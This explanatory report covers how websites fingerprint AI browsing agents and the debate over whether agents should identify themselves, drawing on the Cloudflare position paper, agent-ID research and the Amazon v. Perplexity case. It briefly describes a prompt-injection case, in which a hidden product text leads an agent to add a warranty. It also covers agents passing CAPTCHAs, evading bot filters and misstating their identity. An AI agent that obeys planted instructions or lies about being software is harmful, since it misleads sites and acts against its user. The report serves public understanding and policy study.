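# Identifying and Fingerprinting AI Agents on the Open Web

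## What a website sees of a visitor, and what AI agents change

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on websites towards a goal that its user has set. The user might ask it to book a flight, return a pair of shoes or watch for a flat to rent. The agent opens pages, reads them, clicks, fills in forms and sometimes pays. Websites have dealt with automated visitors since the 1990s, but most were fairly easy to identify because they fetched pages in bulk and did nothing that a customer would do. Many AI agents use the same browsers as people, for the same tasks, so a site may have no obvious sign that the visitor is software.

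People who run websites, build agents and write internet standards disagree about whether AI agents should identify themselves to the sites they visit. Some think they should. Others think an agent acting for a person should have to disclose no more than that person's browser does. A third group wants sites to check what a visitor has permission to do and how it behaves, rather than who or what it is. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on what a site can learn about any visitor that requests a page.

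### What arrives with a request

Loading a page takes several exchanges between the visitor's device and the site's server, and each one gives the server a little more information about the visitor.

A website has the visitor's IP address from the start because it needs the address to send a reply. The address belongs to a network, such as a home broadband provider, a university or a company that rents out servers in a data centre, and commercial services sell lists that label addresses by type and reputation. A visitor cannot make up an address, because the reply would not reach them, but they can easily send traffic through another machine, called a proxy, so that the site sees the proxy's address instead. Residential proxies send traffic through household connections so that it appears to come from someone's home.

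Sites whose addresses begin with "https" use an encryption protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security). The site next sees the Client Hello, an unencrypted message that the visitor's software sends before encryption begins, listing the TLS versions, ciphers and extensions it supports. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that the contents and their order depend on the software that composed the message, so they often point to a particular program. A tool called JA4 condenses the message into a short code that a site can compare with known codes. Ordinary browser settings don't change the Client Hello, so a visitor who wants a different one needs different networking software.

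Once connected, the browser sends its request with HTTP headers, short lines of text that give details such as the preferred language and any cookies from earlier visits. The User-Agent header names the browser and operating system. It is the weakest evidence because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, it is free text that any client can copy, and a few lines of code can make a download script identify itself as Chrome on Windows.

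After the page loads, a script on it can also read the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, and record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Fingerprinting means recognising software or a device from traits it gives off incidentally in any of these layers. Visitors can falsify what a script reads with some effort, but every altered value has to fit all the others. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran several agents on one MacBook and found that most reported its 1440-by-900 screen and Los Angeles time zone, while an open-source agent called Skyvern reported a 1920-by-1080 screen and New York time.

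### A request and a test

Site owners have long had two tools for dealing with software visitors. The first, robots.txt, is a plain text file at the root of a site in which the owner lists, by program name, the paths that automated visitors should stay out of. Nothing on the server enforces it, and Fayolle and colleagues call it "merely advisory". They tested three common page-fetching programs on an experimental site with a restrictive robots.txt. Scrapy obeyed the file, as it does by default, but cURL and wget never fetched it.

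A CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) blocks a page until the visitor does something that people find easy and programs have found hard, such as reading warped letters. Newer versions often show no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA, for instance, can use cursor movements, cookies and browsing history to estimate whether the visitor is human. Some AI agents now pass these tests too, so passing is weaker evidence that the visitor is human than it used to be.

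### Kinds of automated visitor

The word "bot" covers programs with very different purposes. A crawler fetches pages in bulk for a search index or for training data, and no particular user is waiting for the result. For example, OpenAI's GPTBot gathers training data, and Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot builds a search index. The User-Agent string often includes the crawler's name when the crawler belongs to a large AI company, so a site can write robots.txt rules for that crawler.

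Some assistants fetch a page only to answer a user's question. When someone asks ChatGPT when a museum opens, for example, a fetcher named ChatGPT-User immediately retrieves the museum's page. A user prompted the visit, but the fetcher does not act on the page. Fayolle and colleagues tried general-purpose assistants of this kind and found that they typically just downloaded the page, without running scripts or pressing buttons. The team left them out of its main experiment because a site could detect them so easily.

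A language model only produces output such as text, so an AI agent needs a harness, the software that turns this output into clicks, typing and scrolling on the page. In the usual loop, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the harness gives the model the current state of the page as underlying code, an annotated screenshot or both. The model outputs an action, the harness performs it in the browser, and the loop repeats with the updated page. Older automation tools such as Selenium also control real browsers, but they follow steps a programmer wrote in advance, so an unexpected challenge tends to stop them.

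Where an agent's browser runs matters a great deal to the site. A cloud agent's browser runs on the servers of the operator (the company or person that runs the agent), so the site deals with the operator's machine. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is a cloud agent. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine and can open a browser and fill out forms, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). A local agent runs on the user's own device, often inside the user's own browser and logged-in accounts. Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, both work this way. The open-source agent Browser Use has both cloud and local versions.

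### One flight booking, made three ways

Suppose someone in Lyon personally books a flight to Lisbon, using Chrome on a laptop at home. The airline's server receives a French household's IP address, a Client Hello typical of Chrome, and headers that identify the browser as Chrome and the preferred language as French. The script on the page reads the laptop's screen size, fonts, and time zone, which is set to Paris. The person fills in the form unevenly, pausing and making corrections. Wang and colleagues often saw people press the next key before releasing the previous one.

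If the same traveller gives the job to a cloud agent, almost everything technical about the visit changes, because the laptop in Lyon never contacts the airline. When Fayolle and colleagues tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in early 2026, it always arrived from Cloudflare's infrastructure in the European Union, and its Client Hello matched no other program in the study. The cloud version of Browser Use arrived through 35 networks, nearly all of them with addresses that did not look like a data centre's. That service relies on residential proxies in the United States, so an airline might see its customer from Lyon connect from an American home address.

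The script on the page would also pick up oddities. In tests by Wang and colleagues, which included a mock flight booking, ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, Calibri. It pasted text into the form with Ctrl+V while reporting that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. The airline learns about the traveller from the form itself, which gives the name, dates and payment card. If the traveller has given the agent a password, the airline also sees a regular customer's account open on an unfamiliar machine.

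Most of these differences disappear with a local agent. When the traveller asks Claude for Chrome to make the booking, the request comes from the same home IP address. Fayolle and colleagues recorded the same three JA4 codes for Claude for Chrome as for a person using that version of Chrome by hand. The cookies, logins, screen and time zone are also the traveller's own. On a Mac, Wang and colleagues found that these readings alone could not distinguish Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas browser. The agent's behaviour can still give it away. By default, Claude filled a text field in a single step with no keystrokes, which no person does at a keyboard. Both research teams distinguished agents from people in controlled tests, but newer versions have since replaced the ones they tested.

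### Four questions in one

"Identifying an agent" can mean finding out whether a visitor is software, which product it is, who operates it, or whom it acts for. People often argue about identification without saying which of these they mean, and a website can easily know one without knowing the others.

Of the four questions, a CAPTCHA tries to answer only whether the visitor is software, and the answer can change during a visit. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe "hybrid" sessions that Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, now sees on its network. In these sessions, a person browses a shop, hands the checkout to an automated assistant and may later take over again. The traveller in Lyon could pick the flight and leave only the passenger form to Claude.

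A website can know which product is visiting without knowing which copy of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion at IETF 127, a meeting of the body that writes many internet standards, about how imprecisely existing practice distinguishes software from one running instance of it. Agents that start subagents make the problem worse, since the program that contacts the airline may be one the traveller has never heard of.

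The operator is often the product's maker, as Meta is with Muse, but a traveller who downloads Browser Use and runs it on a laptop to make a booking is both user and operator. The product's name then identifies a software project that had no part in the booking. A declaration, which is an agent's statement that it is an agent, can therefore be truthful and still not help a site find anyone responsible. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing automated clients' requests with a cryptographic key, mainly helps a site identify which service sent a request.

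A website may learn very little about the user from technical traces but a lot from the task. An airline, for example, needs a passenger's name to issue a ticket, whether a person or an agent enters it. The passenger may not be the user, though, since people also book flights for others, such as their parents or bosses.

What a site needs to know about a visitor depends on why it is asking. Flanagan lists several reasons: settling liability, serving agents better, security, and protecting a business model that relies on people seeing ads. An airline that wants to offer agents a plainer booking page needs to know only that the visitor is software. If it is seeking payment for a botched booking, it needs to identify the operator or the user, and the product's name is unlikely to help much. An overloaded server can limit how many requests it accepts from any one visitor without identifying anybody.

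Authorisation, meaning whether the visitor may do what it is trying to do, is separate from all four. Flanagan observes that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about this. The airline could be certain that it is dealing with Muse, that Meta runs it and that a particular customer sent it, and still not know whether the customer agreed to a non-refundable fare at twice the expected price. An agent can also show that it has authority for an action without revealing who granted it, much as a theatre ticket admits its holder without a name.

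*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can now sign in to websites with credentials from ChatGPT's password manager. A site that accepts the password treats the visitor as the account holder, with all the account holder's rights. The password doesn't show that an agent is present or what limits the user set.

### How many agents there are, and what the traffic figures count

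Consumer AI agents came into wide use in the autumn of 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's agent, Muse, since 8 September (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them, or more than 2.5 million people, used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. These are Meta's own figures, and people who set up an agent don't necessarily rely on it.

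OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to those paying $20 on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On the same day, it extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on the accounts the user connects.

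Agents may not always use pages built for people. Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol that would let a consumer's agent deal directly with a business's agent. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move that way eventually, though unevenly.

The widely quoted figures for automated web traffic measure something else, and their percentages are shares of different quantities. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gathers counts from Cloudflare and from two security firms, Thales and HUMAN Security. Two secondary sources, the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) and VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*, report further Cloudflare numbers.

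| Share | Of what | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5% automated | Requests for web pages, on sites that use Cloudflare | June 2026 | Osmonbekov |
| 53% bots | Web traffic as Thales measures it | 2026 report | Osmonbekov |
| 20.3% AI crawlers | Bot traffic only, as Cloudflare measures it | May 2026 | Digital Applied |
| 4.2% AI bots | Requests for web pages, on sites that use Cloudflare | 2025 average | VPNCentral |
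| 67.5% training crawlers | AI-driven traffic only, as HUMAN Security measures it | 2026 report | Osmonbekov |

Cloudflare's 57.5 percent had barely changed by September, when Rijo gave it as 57.4. The figure is a share of requests, and a crawler can request an entire site while a person reads one article, so it does not show that most visitors are machines. It leaves out video, mobile apps, games and email, and it covers only the millions of sites for which Cloudflare handles traffic, a large sample of the web. It is also an estimate. Cloudflare's *Glossary* describes a score from 1 to 99 for how likely a request is to have come from a bot, and Cloudflare's *Bot classes* puts scores below 30 on the automated side. Thales, using its own data and methods, dates the moment when bots overtook people to 2023, three years before Cloudflare does. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook,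 told Osmonbekov that no provider sees the whole web and that there is no standard way of counting.

AI agents are a small part of any of these totals. If AI crawlers make up a fifth of bot traffic, most of the rest probably comes from older kinds of bots, such as search indexers, uptime monitors and scrapers. HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851 percent in a year, but growth that steep usually starts from a very low base, and some of it may reflect better detection. Training crawlers accounted for two-thirds of the AI-driven traffic HUMAN counted, which leaves at most a third for scrapers, assistants and agents together.

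The counts probably also miss many agents. Osmonbekov notes that detection systems register traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature, and that agents that imitate human browsing routinely get past the older filters. A local agent filling in an airline's form from its user's own copy of Chrome may well be counted as a person.

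## The case that agents should announce themselves

People who think agents should announce themselves want an agent to at least disclose that it is one. Most also want to know who operates it, and some want a way to recognise the user.

The most detailed arguments that agents should announce themselves come from Cloudflare and from Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Cloudflare bases its argument on the burden agents place on websites, while Chan and several groups of co-authors base theirs on what investigators need when an agent causes harm.

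### The Intermediation Principle

The fullest statement from industry is Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper by Bryan Becker about cloud agents such as Muse and Dots. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, explains that Becker regards such an agent as an intermediary, which the site sees instead of the user. Sites that distrusted older intermediaries, such as VPNs and other proxies, could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. Becker thinks this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents, presumably because a site would then be turning away much of its business.

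That point may be some way off. Cloudflare told reporters in August that AI agent traffic had grown by about 1,700 percent in a year, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか* (2026), but Becker gives neither agents' current share of traffic nor a date for the crossover.

Under Becker's Intermediation Principle, the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A site should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent, as if that person had visited directly. Becker also wants the agent and its operator to be recognisable and accountable, "because an Agent can do what no User could".

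An agent could meet the demand for information about itself and its operator with a truthful declaration. The demand for information about users goes further, because the site would also need to learn something about the person behind the agent. Cloudflare's answer is a pseudonymous code for each user, the Hashed User ID, and a coalition to take the idea to standards bodies.

### The costs to websites

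Becker lists 14 problems that agents create and argues that nearly all of them fall on websites. The main ones concern disputed purchases, account security, advertising and server capacity.

Suppose an agent misreads a request and buys a non-refundable ticket, and the customer tells the bank they never agreed to it. The bank may reverse the payment. The seller would normally contest the reversal with evidence that the order came from the customer's usual device and address, but a cloud agent leaves no such evidence. If the agent had declared itself, the seller could have asked for explicit confirmation before taking the money.

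Account security has a similar problem, because many checks for stolen passwords are checks for human behaviour. *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents*, from Gradient, an investor in agent companies, gives the example of "impossible travel", a check that flags an account when its logins come from places too far apart for a person to have travelled between them. An agent running on servers on several continents can trigger this check while doing what the customer asked. Sites also log people out when they seem to have walked away, and treat one device as one person. If a site can't tell agents from thieves, it has to lock out some real customers or relax checks that protect them.

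Publishers lose advertising income when an agent reads an article and summarizes it for its user, because they serve the page but no person sees the adverts. Capacity is also a problem, because sites plan for human visitors, who eventually stop browsing. The clearest figures on server costs concern crawlers. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare wades into the battle over AI consent and compensation* mentions a major sports site that reportedly had 13 million visits from AI bots in a month and only 600 human users. An agent acting for one person makes far fewer requests, so the figure is weak evidence of what agents cost sites today.

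Cloudflare has a commercial interest here because it sells bot management. One day before Becker's paper, it promoted new controls over personal agents in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). In September, its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) promised site owners tools to see who visits, decide who gets in and charge for access. The company also sells Precursor, which watches a visitor's whole session for signs of automation, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. Cloudflare can therefore earn money both from detecting silent agents and from managing the ones that declare themselves. This gives it a reason to overstate the costs, though they may still be real.

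Some companies that build or host agents also want agents to announce themselves. Browserbase, which provides browsers for AI applications, complains that defences against abuse also block agents doing useful work, and it has partnered with Cloudflare on signed identities. Google, which makes both agents and the reCAPTCHA test, made a similar complaint at a standards meeting in Madrid. Its *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025) describes agents as "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems link automation with abuse, and says they will need special treatment to succeed. Lee and Elmore, writing for Cloudflare, say that agents declaring themselves "should reduce friction" with sites that want to allow what they do.

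### Why a welcome customer's agent might still be different

Site owners demanded that crawlers identify themselves before they demanded it of agents. In 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in a statement carried by Silicon Canals that anyone crawling sites must "be who they say they are". Extending the rule to agents requires a further argument, because an agent usually acts for a user whose own visit the site owner would have welcomed.

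One reason for agents to announce themselves is that much of the web relies on human limits. Agents work around the clock and in parallel, and in Becker's words they "put up with friction no person would". A restaurant that takes free bookings online relies on few people bothering to reserve five tables and cancel four. An agent could do that every evening with no trouble to its user. If a thousand customers' agents did it, the restaurant would have a serious problem, even though no single customer had done much.

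Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read. A language model receives the text of a page along with its user's request, and it can mistake the page's text for part of the request. A dishonest seller on a large marketplace might hide an instruction in a product description for AI systems to add an expensive warranty. The customer's password and card would both be genuine, but the customer wouldn't have asked for the warranty. Web pages can trick people too, but not usually with text they can't see.

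If an agent declared itself at checkout, the marketplace could message the customer and ask them to approve the total. The marketplace would know that the buyer could have been hijacked, but not whether it had been, since a hijacked agent can still truthfully declare itself an agent.

Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, call it naive to treat agents simply as users. They compare AI agents to brokers, estate agents and others who act for someone else, often with incomplete information, and who may unintentionally act against that person's interests. The comparison supports disclosure fairly well, because a seller who knows they are dealing with a broker can ask what the broker is authorized to agree to.

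### IDs for investigators

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is about harm to anyone, including people who never dealt with the agent. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. Chan and colleagues worry that an agent can take several consequential steps before a human notices, and that stopping it may also mean finding every subagent it has started. They propose identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

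The simplest identifier shows only that an agent took part in an interaction. A more specific one points to a particular agent and links to an "agent card", which could describe the underlying system, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. Different people might read different parts. For example, a bank and the other party to a transaction might both see the identifier on a payment. If a regulator received reports of a scam, it could match the identifier to the card and ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down.

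Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, work this out in more detail. They would give an ID to each instance of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it, because two sessions with the same product can behave very differently. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads investigators to the history of that particular plane. The ID would contain a unique code and some attributes, or links to them. They tentatively suggest starting with the following:

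- a system card, which is the developer's description of the system
- a database of past incidents involving the system
- the IDs of any instance that created this one, and of any it has created

The list does not include the user's identity. The team thinks attaching it may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it.

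One of their scenarios shows how an ID might help with an ordinary malfunction. A shopping agent starts spamming forums and overloading websites, and its user doesn't notice. Each site can block the agent's address or cancel its access token, but the agent can continue on other sites. With an ID, several sites could report the same agent to its operator, who could see the pattern and shut the agent down.

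Another scenario, in which an agent's subagents make scam phone calls, makes a weaker case for IDs. Links between the IDs would lead police from a subagent to the original agent and its user. But the team concedes that police could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also choose an operator that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone company required an ID.

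Later work made the ID one part of a larger system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company subject to the law, much as number plates and a registry link cars to drivers. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, or the agent could show only that a real person is responsible for it. The paper also describes separate channels for agent traffic and ways to report incidents and undo an agent's mistakes.

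They point out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, whereas a way to undo mistakes helps even if few people adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this work and describes infrastructure for identifying agents as increasingly important, but finds infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour less mature. An ID is of little help in an emergency if nobody is ready to act on it.

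### What the position assumes

All of these proposals depend on honest declarations, which the people sites most want to catch have the least reason to make. The 2024 ID proposal covers three kinds of forgery: altering an ID on its way to the site, inventing one in a reputable operator's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing cryptographic tools could defend against all three, but a user could still lend an ID to someone else. They also warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against users, so an ID shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation.

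Supporters can reply that declarations would be useful even if criminals never made them. If nearly all honest agents declared themselves, a silent one would look suspicious. HTTPS became normal in a similar way, without any central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. The comparison is limited, though, because a website can't always tell a silent agent from a person, whereas a browser can always tell when a site lacks HTTPS.

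The case for announcement also depends on sites not using declarations simply to shut agents out. Google is optimistic about this in its presentation, because sites want customers, including those who come through agents. That is probably true of a small shop that would otherwise lose the sale, but less clearly true of a publisher that depends on advertising. One of Cloudflare's new controls lets sites block some agents only on pages that carry adverts. Amazon has gone further and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), existing laws and terms of service give platforms and security providers almost unlimited discretion to block agents. An agent that declares itself could therefore end up worse off than one that doesn't. One incentive suggested in the ID proposal is to let agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs.

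Identifying agents must also preserve users' privacy. Chan and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. A long-lived ID could work like a tracking cookie, letting companies connect one person's visits to a pharmacy, a bank and a job site. Google makes a narrower proposal, which would give each user of an agent service a separate pseudonymous reputation, so that other users aren't penalized for a few abusers, without seeking to learn who the users are. Even a pseudonym can become revealing if it stays the same for long enough or works across many sites.

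### Every visit, or only the important ones?

In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues recommend "limited experimentation" with IDs rather than asking for them everywhere. They say IDs seem most justified when agents make large financial transactions or contact people. A payment service might limit how often agents without IDs can use it, but Chan and colleagues say it should still let those agents use it.

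Cloudflare's complaints cover more of a visit, but they don't all justify the same disclosure. Fraud and password abuse matter mostly when someone logs in, pays or changes an account, so a site could ask for a declaration only at those points. Advertising and capacity are concerns on every page, but a publisher worried about unseen adverts only needs to know that the visitor is software. An overloaded site can limit requests without any disclosure.

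A rule that covered only large transactions would miss the restaurant bookings, because each one is too small to count as consequential. That is a good reason to ask agents for a simple declaration on some low-value actions too, though not for the user's name.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) favours open access for agents, but it also offers another reason for them to declare themselves on ordinary visits. It argues that an agent should have the same presumption of access as the person it represents, but that gathering material for commercial training or for many users at once needs new rules. On this view, identification is still needed because a site has some reason to ask whether a visitor is acting for one person or collecting pages for a company, even if it has no reason to ask who the person is.

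The case is weaker for local agents, which Becker treats separately, because they don't hide the customer's usual device from the site. The main remaining reasons for declaring are that the agent doesn't tire and that a malicious page could hijack it. Those are decent reasons for a shop to want a declaration before it takes a payment, but much weaker reasons for a newspaper to want one before it shows an article.

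## The case that an agent acting for a person owes no announcement

People who hold the opposite view start from the local agent. They argue that someone who asks software in their own browser to reorder printer ink has visited the shop with a tool of their choosing, much as if they had used a password manager. They accept that a shop can set rules about what its visitors do, but deny that it is entitled to know what software its visitors use.

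### The browser as the user's agent

Web standards have long called the browser a "user agent", which is where the User-Agent header gets its name. *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, applies the term to any program that fetches and displays web pages for someone and acts on those pages for them. Under the draft, such software owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty, and puts the user's interests first when they conflict with someone else's. W3C has not endorsed the draft, but the idea predates it. Nottingham, in *The Internet is for End Users*, explains why the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, wants standards decisions to favour end users when their interests conflict with others'.

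People use browser tools to change how they read and use sites. An ad blocker removes adverts, a screen reader reads text aloud and a password manager fills in login forms. People use these tools without asking the site first, and browsers don't notify a site that a screen reader is running. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says in its statement of principles for the web that people who browse with assistive technology "need not ask the site's permission".

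Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by someone who helped write that statement, makes the fullest argument for extending the tradition to AI agents. A shopper can already scroll past sponsored results by hand. An agent can do it for them, and can rank the products by the shopper's preferences instead of the shop's, without the shop building anything or agreeing to it. The post also warns that if a site can use its terms of use to require agents to identify themselves, it could use the same terms to forbid ad blockers, and then sue a browser maker such as Brave, whose browser includes one, for not identifying itself.

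Site owners never fully accepted this tradition. Many sites detect ad blockers and ask readers to switch them off, and the publisher Axel Springer sued the ad-blocking company Eyeo. The tradition describes what browser makers think they owe their users, and it doesn't oblige a site to serve everybody. But sites that object to a tool have had to detect it themselves, because the browser doesn't report it.

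### Perplexity's argument

Perplexity has defended this position more publicly than any other company, first against Cloudflare and then against Amazon.

After Cloudflare accused it of disguising its crawlers, Perplexity replied with *Agents or Bots?* (August 2025). Perplexity argues that its assistant differs from a crawler because it fetches pages only when a user asks a question, and doesn't store them or train on them. It points out that Google's own user-triggered fetchers put the user's request ahead of robots.txt. Perplexity warns that if companies like Cloudflare decide which assistants get through, the result will be a "two-tiered internet" in which people's access depends on whether those companies approve of their tools.

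The distinction is reasonable, but it helps a site only if it can tell the two kinds of visitor apart. Perplexity criticises Cloudflare for failing to do so, and says Cloudflare blamed it for millions of daily requests that came from other Browserbase customers. A truthful declaration by the agent would be one of the simplest ways to avoid such a mistake.

Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity's Comet had misidentified itself as Google Chrome, and said that it required all AI agents to act transparently in its store. Perplexity answered that an agent acting at a user's direction has the "same permissions" as the user, according to *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*. If a customer may log in, compare two kettles and buy one, software that does this on the customer's instructions needs no new access.

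A person's permission does seem to allow an agent to act for them, but it doesn't determine what the agent should disclose. Someone who collects a parcel for a neighbour has the neighbour's permission, but the post office may still ask who they are.

Perplexity also questions Amazon's motives. In its November statement, reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it said Amazon cared more about showing customers adverts and steering them with upsells than about making shopping easier. It also said that companies have no right to discriminate against users over which AI they choose to represent them. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity argued in its April 2026 appeal brief that Amazon wanted Comet to carry a distinct label so that it could block the assistant and make customers look at adverts. The brief draws on internal complaints at Amazon that advertisers don't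 pay to show adverts to "automated agents". Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025.

Amazon's public reply partly supports this suspicion. It told Digital Commerce 360 that shopping apps should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate", and that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet. Amazon therefore wanted to be able to refuse agents as well as recognise them. It also said that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience and put their data at risk, and the security concern could be valid even if Amazon also had a commercial motive.

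Perplexity defends its use of the Chrome label by saying that it has no legal duty to use a particular one, and that other browsers built on the same code, including Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera, send substantially the same text. Educated Guesswork explains that many sites read the User-Agent header and switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers imitate the dominant one. Chrome's own header mentions Mozilla and Safari for the same reason.

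This argument works well for the User-Agent header, which nobody has taken literally for years, but less well for an agent that ticks a box saying "I am not a robot". Someone with no duty to volunteer a fact can still do wrong by lying when asked about it, and the user-agent tradition does little to justify that lie.

### What a site could do with a label

The competition argument is strongest where the site runs its own agent. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had more than 300 million users in 2025, according to PPC Land. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group supporting Perplexity in the appeal, points out in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that Rufus covers only products sold on Amazon, while Comet can compare prices across shops. If Amazon could identify and block Comet, shoppers could not use it to compare other shops' prices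 with those of the world's largest seller.

EFF cites an estimate that airlines such as Southwest were able to raise some prices by more than 20 percent by undermining services that compared air fares, costing travellers about $7.3 billion a year. The airlines used legal threats rather than labels, so the estimate indicates how much shutting out comparison tools can cost travellers, but doesn't predict the effect of labelling agents.

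Amazon also has an agent, "Buy for Me", that buys from independent retailers' websites. Perplexity complains that the tool lists these retailers' products without asking them. Publishers supporting Amazon reply that the tool clearly identifies itself as an AI agent, according to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing*. Both points can be true, since an agent can identify itself without having the retailer's consent.

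A rule against excluding rival agents would address the competition concern even if agents identified themselves. But as the last section described, sites now have almost unlimited discretion to block agents, so an agent that identified itself would depend on a competitor's goodwill.

Sites could also let labelled agents in but treat them worse. A hotel might show them higher prices, or hide its cheapest rooms, expecting that an agent would always find them. Most evidence that sites treat visitors differently by label comes from browsers, and it concerns missing features rather than prices. Still, a shopper who sends an agent to compare prices needs it to see what other customers see.

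Researchers who investigate websites have the same need. EFF describes how ProPublica journalists used software that simulated a customer without a Prime subscription and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. In another study, researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, who were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. If software like this had to announce itself, a company could show it a fairer page than the one its customers get.

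Sites can also treat labeled agents better, for example by giving them a simpler booking page. That is a reason to let agents declare themselves when it suits their users, which this position allows.

The argument from disability mostly extends existing practice. EFF warns that if sites could use anti-hacking law against tools that change how people browse, they could forbid screen readers and other accessibility features. An agent that fills in forms may do a similar job for someone who can't use a mouse or keyboard. Declaring the agent wouldn't reveal the disability, because most people who use agents don't have one. But a ban on declared agents would do the most harm to people who have no other way to complete the form. If the site made an exception for them, they would have to disclose their disability to the site to use it.

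### How far the allies go

Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations joined EFF's brief. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a separate brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), that journalists and researchers depend on tools resembling Comet. Publishers' groups, including the News/Media Alliance (2026), sided with Amazon. In August the appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity. According to EFF, the court reasoned that users, rather than Perplexity, operate the assistant.

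These supporters were backing something narrower than an agent's right not to identify itself. Both briefs are about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from 1986, should apply to a tool like Comet. EFF's brief takes no position on whether agents should identify themselves, so someone could agree with all of it and still want agents to carry a label. Mozilla's *Anti-hacking laws should not be used to lock up the open internet* accepts that agents raise "many challenging legal and policy questions" but objects to using this law to answer them.

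### What a browser doesn't do

The main replies to this position point to things that an AI agent does and an ordinary browser doesn't.

An agent can send the pages it visits to its operator. According to the court, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Perplexity says the screenshots contain only what the user can see, and that it deletes them within 30 days. The user has chosen this arrangement, but a page can also contain other people's information, such as a relative's delivery address or a message from a seller.

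This difference is real, but it supports limiting what operators keep more than it supports announcing agents to sites. An announcement wouldn't stop the screenshots. Under the W3C draft, the software's duty of honesty is to the user, so the operator should explain the screenshots to the user first.

The operator also helps decide what happens. At the appeal hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, the shopping would stop, so the user couldn't be acting alone. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, and that Amazon would probably be no happier. But it concedes that an operator could also send its own commands through the user's browser without a request from the user. One of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", according to Stockopedia, and said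 that much of the case depended on the proper analogy.

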